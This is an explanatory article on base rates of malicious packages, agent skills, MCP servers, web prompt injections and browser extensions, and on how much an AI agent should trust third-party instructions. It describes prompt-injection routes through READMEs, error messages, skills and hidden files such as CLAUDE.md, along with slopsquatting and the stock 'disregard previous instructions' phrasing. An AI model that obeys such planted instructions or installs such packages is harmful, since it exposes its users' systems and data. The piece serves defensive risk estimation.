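# How much an AI agent should trust third-party instructions, given measured rates of hostile content

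## What does it mean for an agent to trust third-party content, and what does a base rate measure?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out tasks. As it works, it reads a lot of material from people it does not work for, and much of that material contains instructions. Most of it is harmless and some of it is necessary, but some comes from attackers. Security researchers have tried to measure that share in software registries, app stores, web crawls and the newer markets for agent add-ons. Their figures range from a few per million to nearly half, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted.

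### The text an agent meets in one task

Suppose a developer downloads a software project and asks an agent to get it running. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) gave several commercial coding agents this job, with a short request and no hint about security. The agent starts with the README, a text file in which the project's authors explain how to install it, and then reads a requirements file, which lists the packages the project depends on. A package is a bundle of reusable code that the agent downloads from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A Makefile may contain further commands. If the first attempt fails, an error message may name a missing package and suggest installing it, and a search for that message may turn up a forum answer with another command to paste. If the agent has extra tools plugged in, each comes with its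 maker's description of what it does and when to use it.

None of these authors is a principal, meaning a party whose instructions the agent should follow, namely its developer, operator or user. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, operators who build products on Claude, and users who talk to it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly lists OpenAI, developers and users, and gives each instruction an authority level. Under Anthropic's scheme, a document does not gain a principal's standing because a user shared it, and when one Claude model sends work to another, it treats the answer as input rather than as a principal's instructions.

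A third-party instruction is text from anyone other than a principal that tells the reader or the agent to do something. It can be hostile or helpful, like the install command in an honest README. An indirect prompt injection is a third-party instruction that someone places in content so that an agent reading it will do something its principals did not ask for. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), these injections can work because developers build systems in which their own instructions and outside text enter the model as one stream of ordinary language, with no reliable marker of where one ends and the other begins.

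In the setup task, even a reliable marker would still leave a problem, because the user has in effect asked the agent to do what the README describes. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Told Me to Do It* that agents treat such files as guidance for the task and cannot tell a planted step from a normal one. The wording of a step often doesn't show which it is. For example, one common option tells Python's installer to look for packages on an additional server. Bagmar and Saraf found it in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub, by a rough search count, and reviewers regard it as standard practice. An attacker would add the same option to send the agent to the attacker's own server.

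### Believing, following and running

An agent can trust third-party content in three ways. It can believe a statement, such as a claim that the project needs a certain version of Python. It can follow an instruction, treating the text itself as a reason to act. Or it can run code that it has probably not read, which gives that code control of part of the computer with the user's permissions.

An agent can believe what a source says without following the instructions in it. Anthropic's guidance says Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. Claude should treat instructions in any of these inputs as information, not commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, then act on what the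 user wants. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes a similar rule, from the first version of OpenAI's spec, that covers quoted text, attachments and tool outputs.

An error message, for example, is usually good evidence that a package is missing. It is much weaker evidence about which package to install, since whoever wrote the failing program also wrote the message. One of Bagmar and Saraf's twelve test scenarios used an import error that suggested a package under the attacker's control. A library may be safe to run while its README is years out of date, in which case the agent would do well to install the code and ignore the README's steps. A forum answer may contain a diagnosis worth testing and a command that isn't worth running.

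Running code deserves separate treatment because once the code starts, the agent no longer decides what it does. Installing a package from PyPI can run a script from it before the agent uses the package. Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier work on npm which found that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. They divide install safety into three checks: that the package comes from a trusted registry, that it is the one the developer needs (and not one with a lookalike name), and that the version has no known unfixed flaw. An install that follows an accurate, well-meant README can still fail the third check if the README is old.

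A publisher's record is evidence about its usual releases, but it doesn't protect users from an account takeover, in which an attacker captures the publisher's account and uses it to release a hostile version of a trusted item. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 account takeovers between 2018 and 2026, in which attackers with stolen credentials published 41 malicious releases of 15 existing packages. One affected package was axios, a JavaScript library present in about 80% of cloud and code environments, according to Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack*. Its two hostile versions were each available for less than three hours.

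### What counts as hostile

A base rate of hostile content depends on what counts as hostile, which here means made to harm or exploit whoever uses the item. For packages, a working definition comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2023), an industry body that keeps a public database of malicious packages. To qualify, a package must either call for an incident response when installed or used, because of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or send out an identifier that an attacker could directly use against the victim. It must also break the registry's terms or give reasonable grounds for removal.

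That excludes software that is merely vulnerable, meaning it contains an honest mistake that someone else might exploit. The two are catalogued separately. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) explains that identifiers begin with CVE for vulnerabilities and with MAL for malicious packages. The difference matters in practice for an agent because a vulnerable package does damage only if an attacker finds a way to reach the flaw, whereas a hostile one may do its damage during the install. Headlines about "insecure" agent tools are often based on counts of vulnerabilities.

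The definition also excludes spam and clutter. OpenSSF considers empty or trivial packages with misleading names a nuisance rather than malicious, but allows them into its database because they are hard to distinguish from one type of real attack. The database therefore has somewhat more entries than there are hostile packages. A misleading name alone does not show that a package is malicious. Bagmar and Saraf mention sklearn, a harmless placeholder package that gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want scikit-learn, and whose users are told that it is the wrong package.

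App stores define harmful content differently. Google's *Potentially Harmful Applications (PHAs)* covers any app that could put users, their data or their devices at risk, including some that weaken security features and that people install on purpose. The definition can also change. TechRadar's *Google says Play Store is more secure than ever* reports that such apps rose from 0.02% to 0.04% of downloads from Google's store in a year. Only part of that increase reflected greater danger. The main cause was that Google had begun to count click fraud (faking clicks on advertisements), which it had previously handled as a breach of policy.

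Instructions require the same care, perhaps more. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,400 prompt injections on the web. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. A hidden note that forbids AI systems to use a page has the form of an injection and may well disrupt the agent's task, but its author is mostly trying to keep the agent out. The share of pages with injections is therefore an upper limit on the share with hostile injections of the kinds the researchers looked for.

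### A share of what?

A base rate is the share of items in a stated population that are hostile, before anything is known about the particular item. The population has to be stated because at least four are in common use.

The most obvious denominator for a base rate is every item in a registry or store on a given day. Registries delete hostile items once they find them, so the hostile share depends on how quickly they do so as well as on how much attackers upload. Counting only new items avoids this problem. *MalGuard* (2025) examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI in a little over five weeks and confirmed 113 as malicious, or about one in 570. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) used a different detector and found about 2.5 malicious packages a day among 91,949 packages over 37 days, or about one in 1,000. An agent that picked a new package at random would have roughly these odds of getting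 a malicious one, or higher odds if the detectors missed any.

The exposure rate is the share of actual use (installs, page visits, tool calls) that involves hostile items. Because neither agents nor people pick packages at random, it can be far above or below the published share. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 confirmed malicious PyPI packages that together drew 39,420 downloads in three months. The harmless sklearn placeholder gets more than that in a single day, so most hostile packages reach very few users. By contrast, the two hostile versions of Axios would be a negligible share of published items, but Axios is one of the most widely used packages on npm.

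How much the hostile share of downloads differs from the hostile share of listings depends on how concentrated downloads are. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and code that teach an agent a procedure. The top 10% of skills took 47% of all downloads. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of listings were hostile, that all of them were in the other 90%, and that they drew the average number of downloads for that group. They would then account for about 0.6% of downloads. That share would be much lower if hostile skills were among the least downloaded, and it would rise above 1% if attackers pushed theirs into the top 10%.

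The base rate most relevant to an agent's decision is the share of the third-party instructions it encounters that are hostile. To measure this, someone would have to log what agents read and count the harmless instructions too, such as those for installing dependencies. Web crawls do not provide this rate. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, about eight per million, but a page without an injection may contain many instructions or none. Their figures also show that the choice of unit matters, since one injection template appears on 1,463 pages that belong to two hosts (roughly, websites). The number of hosts is the better guide when a site's operator adds an injection to every page, while the number of pages is better when many strangers post to one job board.

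Another reason to measure the rate per instruction is that some kinds of instructions can have a very different base rate of hostility from instructions as a whole. "Install the packages in this file" is routine. Text that tells AI systems to disregard their previous instructions is rare, and almost none of it comes from someone trying to help the user. An agent that notices such wording should stop relying on the rate for the average page and use Bayes' rule to work out how much the wording should change its estimate.

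### From a small rate to a likely encounter

Small rates add up over many items. If each item is hostile with probability *p*, it is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the items are independent of one another, all *n* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of meeting at least one hostile item is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, the chance of encountering at least one hostile item is negligible for a single item, about 1% for 100 items, and about 39% for 5,000 items (1 − 0.9999^5,000). An agent that set up one project a day, with 79 packages each time, would reach 5,000 packages in about nine weeks.

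But it would not have met 5,000 separate risks, because many of those packages would be repeats. The formula assumes independent draws, and in practice both use and hostility cluster. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the error. On a marketplace called Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one security scanner. The marketplace's skills sat in 8,451 repositories (project folders on GitHub), averaging about 7.4 skills each. If flags fell independently and all repositories were the same size, nearly 80% of repositories would contain a flagged skill. The actual figure was 46%, lower because flags cluster and repositories vary in size. That is still more than twice the rate per skill, even though the skills and flags are the same, so a quoted share of "projects" or "publishers" can be much higher than the share of individual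 skills.

When items repeat or cluster, the formula gives a rough upper limit. It gives the chance that the agent encounters a hostile item, not the chance of harm, because harm also requires the agent to act on that item. Whether an operator should accept a given risk depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with a refusal.

### How to read a scanner's count

Nobody can inspect a million items by hand, so nearly every published rate starts with an automated scanner. The number to ask for is its precision, the share of flagged items that are truly hostile. Suppose a scanner flags 300 skills out of 10,000, or 3%. Reviewers check 100 of the flagged skills and judge 20 to be hostile, which makes the precision 20%. The estimated share of hostile skills that the scanner has found is then

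flagged share × precision = 3% × 0.20 = 0.6%

or 60 skills, not 300.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, applied this correction to a census of MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. His scanner looked for security weaknesses rather than hostile content, but the arithmetic is the same. It reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers, which the correction reduced to about 7.6%. For one class, flaws that could let an outsider run commands, the scanner flagged 1.06% of servers. Only 7 of the 42 findings he checked in that class were real, so the corrected figure was 0.18%. He had to correct each class separately because applying the average precision across all classes, 56%, to the command flaws would have given an estimate more than three times too high.

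Precision can be much higher than this when a detector has a narrow task. *MalGuard* flagged 144 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos that users had uploaded and 6 were pranks, including one that only displayed "Crazy Thursday" messages.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for hostile items that the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats his corrected values as lower bounds. Estimating the full share also requires dividing by the scanner's sensitivity, the proportion of hostile items that it flags. At a sensitivity of 50%, the invented 0.6% above becomes 1.2%. Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone has to search through the items that raised no alarm. Xiong and Zhang did this with 180 ClawHub skills, which two reviewers labelled without seeing the scanners' output. The three scanners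 in use there caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought should be flagged. The reviewers' criteria covered more than hostility, and the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry. They do show that a scanner can raise many false alarms and still miss much of what it is meant to detect.

Keyword scans can overcount hostile content and also miss some of it. Khodayari and colleagues searched half of a monthly crawl of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 remained after review. Most of the others were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, which quote the phrases. Without the review, the count would have been more than twice as high for individual matches and three and a half times as high for hosts (999 against 285).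 The reviewed count is still too low, by an unknown amount. A list of English phrases misses other languages, disguised wording and text inside images, and the crawl does not reach most pages behind a login or catch sites that show their injections only to AI agents.

Unaudited counts are the most likely to mislead. Holzbauer and colleagues note that three skill marketplaces reported 6%, 23% and 46.8% of their skills as suspicious or malicious. The researchers then checked 2,887 flagged cases to see whether the code and documentation of the GitHub project each came from explained the flagged behaviour. Fifteen still looked suspicious, which is 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills. The check left out ClawHub, the marketplace with the 46.8% figure, because its skills have no surrounding project to compare them with. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker who built a convincing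 project around a hostile skill could have passed the check. Even so, when two of them reviewed 20 of the flagged repositories by hand, they judged all 18 that were still online to be benign.

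## How much of what is published on npm and PyPI is malicious?

More organisations count malicious packages than malicious agent skills, and they started earlier, but their counts still differ greatly. Sonatype, which sells tools for blocking malicious packages, found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. GitHub, which owns npm, published 7,197 malware advisories for npm that year, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Most of the difference is spam. Excluding spam, very roughly 1% of new packages on either registry are hostile, and the hostile share of downloads is thousands of times smaller.

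### How a package runs code during installation

npm and PyPI are registries that store each package under a unique name. When a developer or an agent requests a package, a package manager downloads it and everything it depends on. Anyone with an email address can publish, and neither registry reviews a first upload, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Most packages accept a range of versions of their dependencies, according to earlier work cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). A hostile new release can therefore reach projects whose developers changed nothing.

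Both npm and PyPI let a package run code while it installs. An npm package can name scripts for the package manager to run before or after it copies the files, and a PyPI package that comes as source code can include a setup script, which the installer runs to build it. Of the 219 malicious PyPI packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% attacked during installation and another 4.2% when a program first imported them, so an agent that installs a malicious package to inspect it has usually already run the attack.

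Checking for install scripts first helps only partly. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) describes a June 2026 campaign that put its trigger in binding.gyp, a build file that also takes effect during installation. A tool that checks only the declared scripts would miss it.

### Why the counts disagree

Sonatype counts a wide range of packages that it thinks developers should avoid. In *Open Source Malware at the Gate*, Sonatype labels 55.9% of the 2025 packages "repository abuse", which includes packages published to collect cryptocurrency rewards or clicks on spam links. Another 27.5% are "potentially unwanted", such as empty packages and demos with passwords left in the code. Sonatype acknowledges that such packages don't necessarily compromise whoever installs them.

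Sonatype can give a package several labels. It labels 3.9% of the packages, or about 17,700, as stealing secrets such as passwords and access tokens. Other labels cover packages that steal information about the computer, download further malware or open a backdoor. Between 26,000 and 65,000 packages have at least one of these four labels, depending on how much the labels overlap.

The spam comes in bursts. Sonatype's running total rose from 877,522 at the end of September 2025 (*Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3*, 2025) to 1,233,219 at the end of the year (*2026 State of the Software Supply Chain*, 2026), so nearly four-fifths of the year's count came in the last quarter. One campaign, IndonesianFoods, published 169,538 packages. Sonatype (2026) reports only 21,764 new packages in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of June the total had passed 1.8 million, and 96.6% of the second quarter's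 packages were on npm. The number of packages that steal secrets has been much steadier, at about 4,200 in the first quarter of 2026 against a quarterly average of 4,400 in 2025.

The open advisory data has the same bulge. In May 2026, Twinkle (2026), an AI agent writing on its owner's blog, downloaded the npm and PyPI records of OSV, a public database of security advisories. A keyword search classed about 214,000 npm records and 12,000 PyPI records as malicious packages. Amazon's researchers, who publish their findings to the OpenSSF list of malicious packages, had identified 188,538 malicious npm packages by then, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research* (2026). In November 2025, AWS linked more than 150,000 packages to a single scheme to farm tokens from tea.xyz, which rewards open-source developers. In early May 2026, the researchers were finding fewer than 100 malicious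 packages a week.

The counts overlap, so adding them together would not help. GitHub says in *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* that more than half of the new npm reports in OpenSSF's list each month originally came from GitHub. A narrower count by the security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). About 90% were on npm and 891 were on PyPI.

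To turn these counts into shares, we need the number of new packages. Sonatype gives 749,700 for npm in 2025.

| Count for 2025 | Packages, nearly all on npm | Share of new npm packages |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype, all categories | about 450,000 | 60% |
| Sonatype, data theft, further malware or backdoors | 26,000–65,000 | 3.5–8.7% |
| Sonatype, theft of secrets only | about 17,700 | 2.4% |
| ReversingLabs, via Security Boulevard | about 9,000 | 1.2% |
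| GitHub advisories | 7,197 | 1.0% |

The 60% falls to about 38% if Sonatype's count of new packages excludes those npm removed. Either way, most of the packages counted as malicious are clutter that an agent has little reason to install. All these percentages slightly overstate the malicious share of new packages, because the counts include hijacked versions of old ones.

The malicious share of PyPI is close to the narrower npm figures. PyPI (2025) reports more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, and the 891 malicious packages ReversingLabs counted would be 0.7% of them. PyPI also processed over 2,000 malware reports, which would be 1.5% if every report was correct and concerned a different new project.

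Results from two detectors support the lower figure. *One Detector Fits All* reported a rate of about one in 1,000 among 91,949 packages over 37 days. PyPI gains only about 13,000 new projects in that time, so most of those packages must have been new versions of existing projects. If nearly all the malicious ones were new projects, they made up 0.7% of new projects. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious packages in three months and counted 8,249 new packages, which implies 2.7%. At the rate PyPI grows, it would gain about 32,500 new projects in three months, and the share would again be 0.7%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the counts cover different periods and each detector misses some malicious packages.

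The share may have risen in 2026. Sonatype lists 2,155 cases of secret theft on PyPI for the second quarter alone, more than twice ReversingLabs' total for all of 2025. Some of that difference could be because Sonatype counts more broadly.

### Who installs the malicious packages

Bulk uploads make up most of the large counts, but few people have a reason to install them. Packages that try to deceive users are more dangerous, though most also reach few people. The 219 PyPI packages averaged 180 downloads each. Some deceptive packages slightly misspell a popular name. Others take the name of a company's private package, so that the package manager fetches the public one by mistake. Many have names that sound useful. Sonatype linked more than 800 packages in 2025 to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and nearly 43% of them had names that referred to common developer tools.

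A few unknown packages spread widely. For example, ambar-src, a new npm package with no legitimate use, was downloaded around 50,000 times before its removal, according to Tenable.

Account takeovers are much rarer, but they can reach far more people. *A Difference Without a Distinction* counts 1,654 established packages that attackers hijacked, with 4,229 malicious versions, in npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. The hijackings came from 33 incidents, since one campaign can hit hundreds of packages. Endor Labs, a security company, found that 92% of npm account takeovers happened in 2025, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains*.

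The largest campaigns used worms, malware that spreads by itself. Shai-Hulud appeared on npm in September 2025 and compromised more than 500 packages within days. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's npm access tokens and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Sola Security's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025) lists 799 packages for a second wave that November, whereas Sonatype's timeline gives only 49. ReversingLabs puts the total for both waves at more than 1,000, which fits the higher count better. The June 2026 campaign that used a build file was another Shai-Hulud wave and affected hundreds of packages.

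In 2026, a group called TeamPCP adapted the worm into a version known as Mini Shai-Hulud. Twinkle names LiteLLM, Telnyx and TanStack among the affected projects. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) breaks the campaign down by package popularity and gives no total. In the surge that began in late April, TeamPCP was behind 64% of the malicious packages with over 10,000 weekly downloads and 84% of those with over a million.

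Hostile versions of established packages usually disappear quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reconstructs 41 of them, including a few from these campaigns. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known case lasted 2.5 days. In 3.1 hours, a package with a million weekly downloads would still get about 18,000 downloads, a hundred times the average for the 219 PyPI packages, although some of those would be of older versions.

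### The odds for four kinds of package

The chance that a package randomly chosen from a registry is hostile depends on how long hostile packages stay online. If arrivals and removals are in balance, the number online equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average time online in years. If that average were 30 days, GitHub's figure of 7,197 arrivals a year would mean about 590 hostile packages on npm. That is one in 7,000 of the 4.2 million names that Churilov gives for July 2026. PyPI, with 2,000 arrivals a year and about 857,000 names, would have one in 5,000. If the average were a year, both would have around one in 500.

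The 30-day figure is a guess. PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, with only one full-time safety employee, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. But those times don't include how long a package was online before someone reported it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until it was discovered in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads.

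A typical download is far safer. Sonatype counts 7.97 trillion downloads from npm and 805 billion from PyPI in 2025. The 219 malicious PyPI packages drew nearly 40,000 downloads in three months, or about one in five million of the roughly 200 billion downloads PyPI would serve in that time at its 2025 rate.

On npm, takeovers probably account for more of the risk. Axios, one of the hijacked packages, averages 108.4 million downloads a week, or about 1.9 million in three hours. If all of those had fetched a hostile version, they would equal one in four million of npm's downloads for 2025. Ten takeovers of that size in a year would raise the rate to one in 400,000. A reasonable guess for either registry is therefore one in a million per download, give or take a factor of ten. Sonatype says modern applications average around 180 dependencies. At one in a million per download, a fresh install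 of such an application would have about a one in 5,600 chance of including something hostile.

An agent choosing a new dependency is more likely to pick a malicious package than the malicious share of all downloads suggests, because much of the download traffic comes from automated systems that fetch the same packages repeatedly. On Maven Central, the Java registry, three cloud providers account for 86% of downloads.

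For an unknown package that is days old, about 1% is a better starting point, and several per cent is possible on npm under Sonatype's broader count. The share should fall as the registry removes the malicious packages it finds, but none of these counts measures how fast. The 1% estimate applies to a new package picked at random, and agents rarely pick packages that way. If an agent is following an instruction in a stranger's README to install a two-day-old package that nobody else uses, 1% is probably too low.

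The last case is a release of a popular package that is only a few hours old. npm received 11.18 million releases in 2025. If the 4,229 hostile versions were spread evenly across the three and a half years of advisories, and releases kept to the 2025 pace, about one release in 9,000 was hostile. If nearly all of them came in 2025 and 2026, it was closer to one in 5,000. These figures cover established packages of all sizes. The rate for popular packages may well be higher because attackers prefer them, but a proper estimate would need a count of their releases. The risk also varies greatly from day to day and is much higher while a worm is spreading.

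### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these names, publish malware under them and wait for a model to suggest them again, an attack known as slopsquatting. In April 2026, Churilov gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries. The models had invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of them, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models.

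Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. One carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. If 4.5% of models' package mentions are invented and 1.1% of invented names get registered, roughly one mention in 2,000 points to a name that has since been registered, and one in 50,000 to known malware. This assumes that models repeat the registered names as often as the other invented names. The list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, with no detectable effect on registrations, but the study could have detected only a large effect.

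Old malware adds to the problem. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

The models in this test could not look anything up. An agent that searches the registry before installing should make fewer such mistakes, but it needs to check more than whether the package exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small, locally run models were already on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or look-alikes. Some of its 300 prompts were deliberate bait, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

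Models also hallucinate version numbers, which is more common but less dangerous. When Sonatype asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for about 37,000 dependencies, 27.76% of the versions it recommended didn't exist. An outsider can't publish a new version of someone else's package without gaining access to it, so the install usually fails.

A hostile package can also target the agent directly. Twinkle describes TrapDoor, a campaign of 36 packages in May 2026 that planted files that coding agents read for instructions, such as CLAUDE.md. Invisible characters in these files carried commands for the agent's next session.

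### Waiting before installing a new release

Most hijacked releases disappear within hours, so an agent can avoid many of them by refusing any version below a certain age. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, and the package managers npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv introduced waiting periods in 2025 or 2026, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 hostile releases in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. A one-day wait would therefore reduce the estimated risk from one in 5,000 to about one in 40,000. The sample is small, though, and attackers could respond by delaying the harmful behaviour.

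The same study tested another check, which makes pnpm refuse a release if the records of how it was published are weaker than those of earlier releases. It flagged only 17 of the 41, but these included all five that outlasted a one-day wait. It also blocked the latest versions of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, mostly because a maintainer had published one genuine security fix by hand. In 15 of the 17, the attackers had enough access to add the missing records.

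Waiting is less useful against look-alikes and invented names, and OpenSourceMalware warns that it can be useless. A hostile package that nobody reports will still be available after the wait. The wait also has to apply to each version, not just to the package. The malicious version of ambar-src came out three days after the package first appeared, so an agent that checked only the package's age could have installed it within minutes of its release. Removal from the main registry doesn't protect everyone either, since *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors (servers that copy the registry).

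The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive later. Delaying a routine update by a few days does little harm and may spare the project a faulty release. But if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, waiting to install the fix could easily be more dangerous than installing it at once. A sensible default for an agent is to wait several days, except for specific versions that a trusted advisory identifies as urgent fixes. The operator should set the wait explicitly. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it will still install a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements.

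## How often are browser extensions and mobile apps harmful in stores that review them?

npm and PyPI publish a new package first and look for malware afterwards. The main stores for browser extensions and mobile apps review each item before anyone can install it. Review keeps out a lot, but what gets through can stay for a long time. About 4% of the extensions listed in the Chrome Web Store between July 2020 and May 2023 were ones that Google later removed as malware, on average more than a year after their last update. Google Play probably does much better, although the latest yearly reports from Google and Apple give no such rate for their app stores. In several of the largest recent cases, an extension was harmless when it passed review and turned hostile in a later update.

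### Malware in the Chrome Web Store

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking or translation. Many extensions can read and change the pages a user visits. If an agent works in the same browser, these extensions can also read and change what the agent sees.

According to Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), a machine-learning system checks each new extension for suspicious behaviour, and then a human reviewer looks at its images, description and published policies. Depending on the results, Google may examine the code more thoroughly. It keeps monitoring extensions after publication, and if it finds a severe risk, it removes the extension and disables it in every browser that has it.

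In the same post, Google says that less than 1% of installs from the store in 2024 included malware. The risk to each user could still be substantial, because *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that a typical user has 8 to 12 extensions. If each had a full 1% chance of containing malware, a user with ten would have nearly a 10% chance of having at least one malicious extension. Google published the figure on 20 June, so it covers less than half the year and only the malware Google had found by then.

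Older data suggest that much of it would still have been undiscovered. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used a daily archive of the store to identify which extensions Google removed over almost three years and why.

| Extensions listed, July 2020 to May 2023 | Number | Share | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as malware | 10,426 | 4.1% | 280 million |
| Removed for other policy violations | 15,404 | 6.1% | 63.3 million |
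| Known to be vulnerable | 184 | 0.1% | 2.9 million |
| No known problem | 226,762 | 89.7% | about 2.5 billion |

The user figures count a person once for each extension they use, and the last figure is an estimate based on the group's average of 11,000 users. The count of vulnerable extensions comes from an earlier study that searched for one type of flaw, so the real number is probably much higher.

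The malware had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. If detection usually takes that long, Google would not yet have found much of the malware that people installed in early 2024 when it published its figure that June. This may partly explain why malware accounts for about 10% of the users in the table but less than 1% of Google's installs. Unlike Google's figure, the table also includes people who installed an extension while it was still harmless, and it adds up removals over several years.

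The method used for npm also gives a rough estimate of the share of extensions that were malicious on any one day. Google removed about 3,700 malicious extensions a year, and they stayed online for an average of 380 days, so roughly 3,800 were online at any time. The store shrank from 157,000 extensions to 124,000 over the period, so 2.5–3% of its extensions were malicious. On npm, which has no review, the share would be only about 0.2% even if hostile packages stayed online for a year.

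That doesn't mean review makes a store more dangerous. npm's millions of old packages lower its percentage of hostile ones, and the malware in extension stores is different. One group of 863 extensions with matching code consisted mainly of wallpapers that sent users to a custom search page. Such an extension is a nuisance and may track its users, but it is usually less harmful than a package that steals cloud credentials.

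Still, reviewers missed some easy cases. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with an identical background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations, about a month apart, although none had changed in the meantime. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) notes that Google's rules call for suspending publishers who repeatedly break them. Yet Google had removed 1,041 of one developer's extensions for malware, and the developer still had 434 in the store.

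Newer work mostly counts cases without giving a rate for the whole store. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* gathered 341 known malicious extensions, 187 of them from earlier reports. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported a campaign with 13.4 million installs that redirected users' searches through its operators' servers. The campaign's 319 extensions would be about 0.2% of the store if it has 180,000 extensions, the highest recent estimate. Its installs equal about 0.8% of the 1.6 billion active users that Chrome extensions had in 2023, though some may no longer be active.

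### Trusted extensions that turn hostile

Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically by default, so someone who chose a safe extension can later receive a hostile version without doing anything. An outsider usually needs stolen credentials to publish a hostile version of a popular npm package, but the hostile version of an extension often comes from its owner or from someone who bought it from the owner.

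Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five extensions from a group known as ShadyPanda, with 300,000 users in total, behaved normally for years until an update in mid-2024 let them download and run new code every hour. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that one of the five, Clean Master, had earned "Featured" and "Verified" status before the change. The 4.3 million users in both titles include those affected by a separate spyware operation. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, lists a later report that links the group to 8.8 million infected browsers.

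Other extensions have collected conversations with AI assistants. Urban VPN Proxy had more than 6 million Chrome users and a 4.7-star rating. Koi, the security company that also exposed ShadyPanda, found that an update on 9 July 2025 made the extension copy everything users typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants, along with the replies. It did this even when the VPN was off. Seven more listings from the same publisher, on Chrome and Edge, contained the same code, for a total of over 8 million users. All but one of the eight listings had a "Featured" badge.

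Urban VPN is a slightly less clear case of hostility, because its privacy policy disclosed that it collected the conversations and shared them for marketing. But people who had installed it before July never saw the updated consent prompt, Google's rules forbid passing user data to data brokers, and the effect on an agent's user is much the same as that of spyware.

Some extensions become malicious after a sale. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happened to QuickLens, with 7,000 users, and ShotBird, with 800, after an apparent change of owner. QuickLens also had a "Featured" badge. According to SC Media, its update of 17 February 2026 asked for new permissions and removed protections that stop foreign scripts from running on a page. The extension then used ClickFix, a trick that uses a fake error or security check to get people to run a command.

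An extension can insert a ClickFix message, which is a hostile third-party instruction, into a page without the site owner's involvement. An agent could therefore read an attacker's text on a well-known site it trusts, however good the site's own record is.

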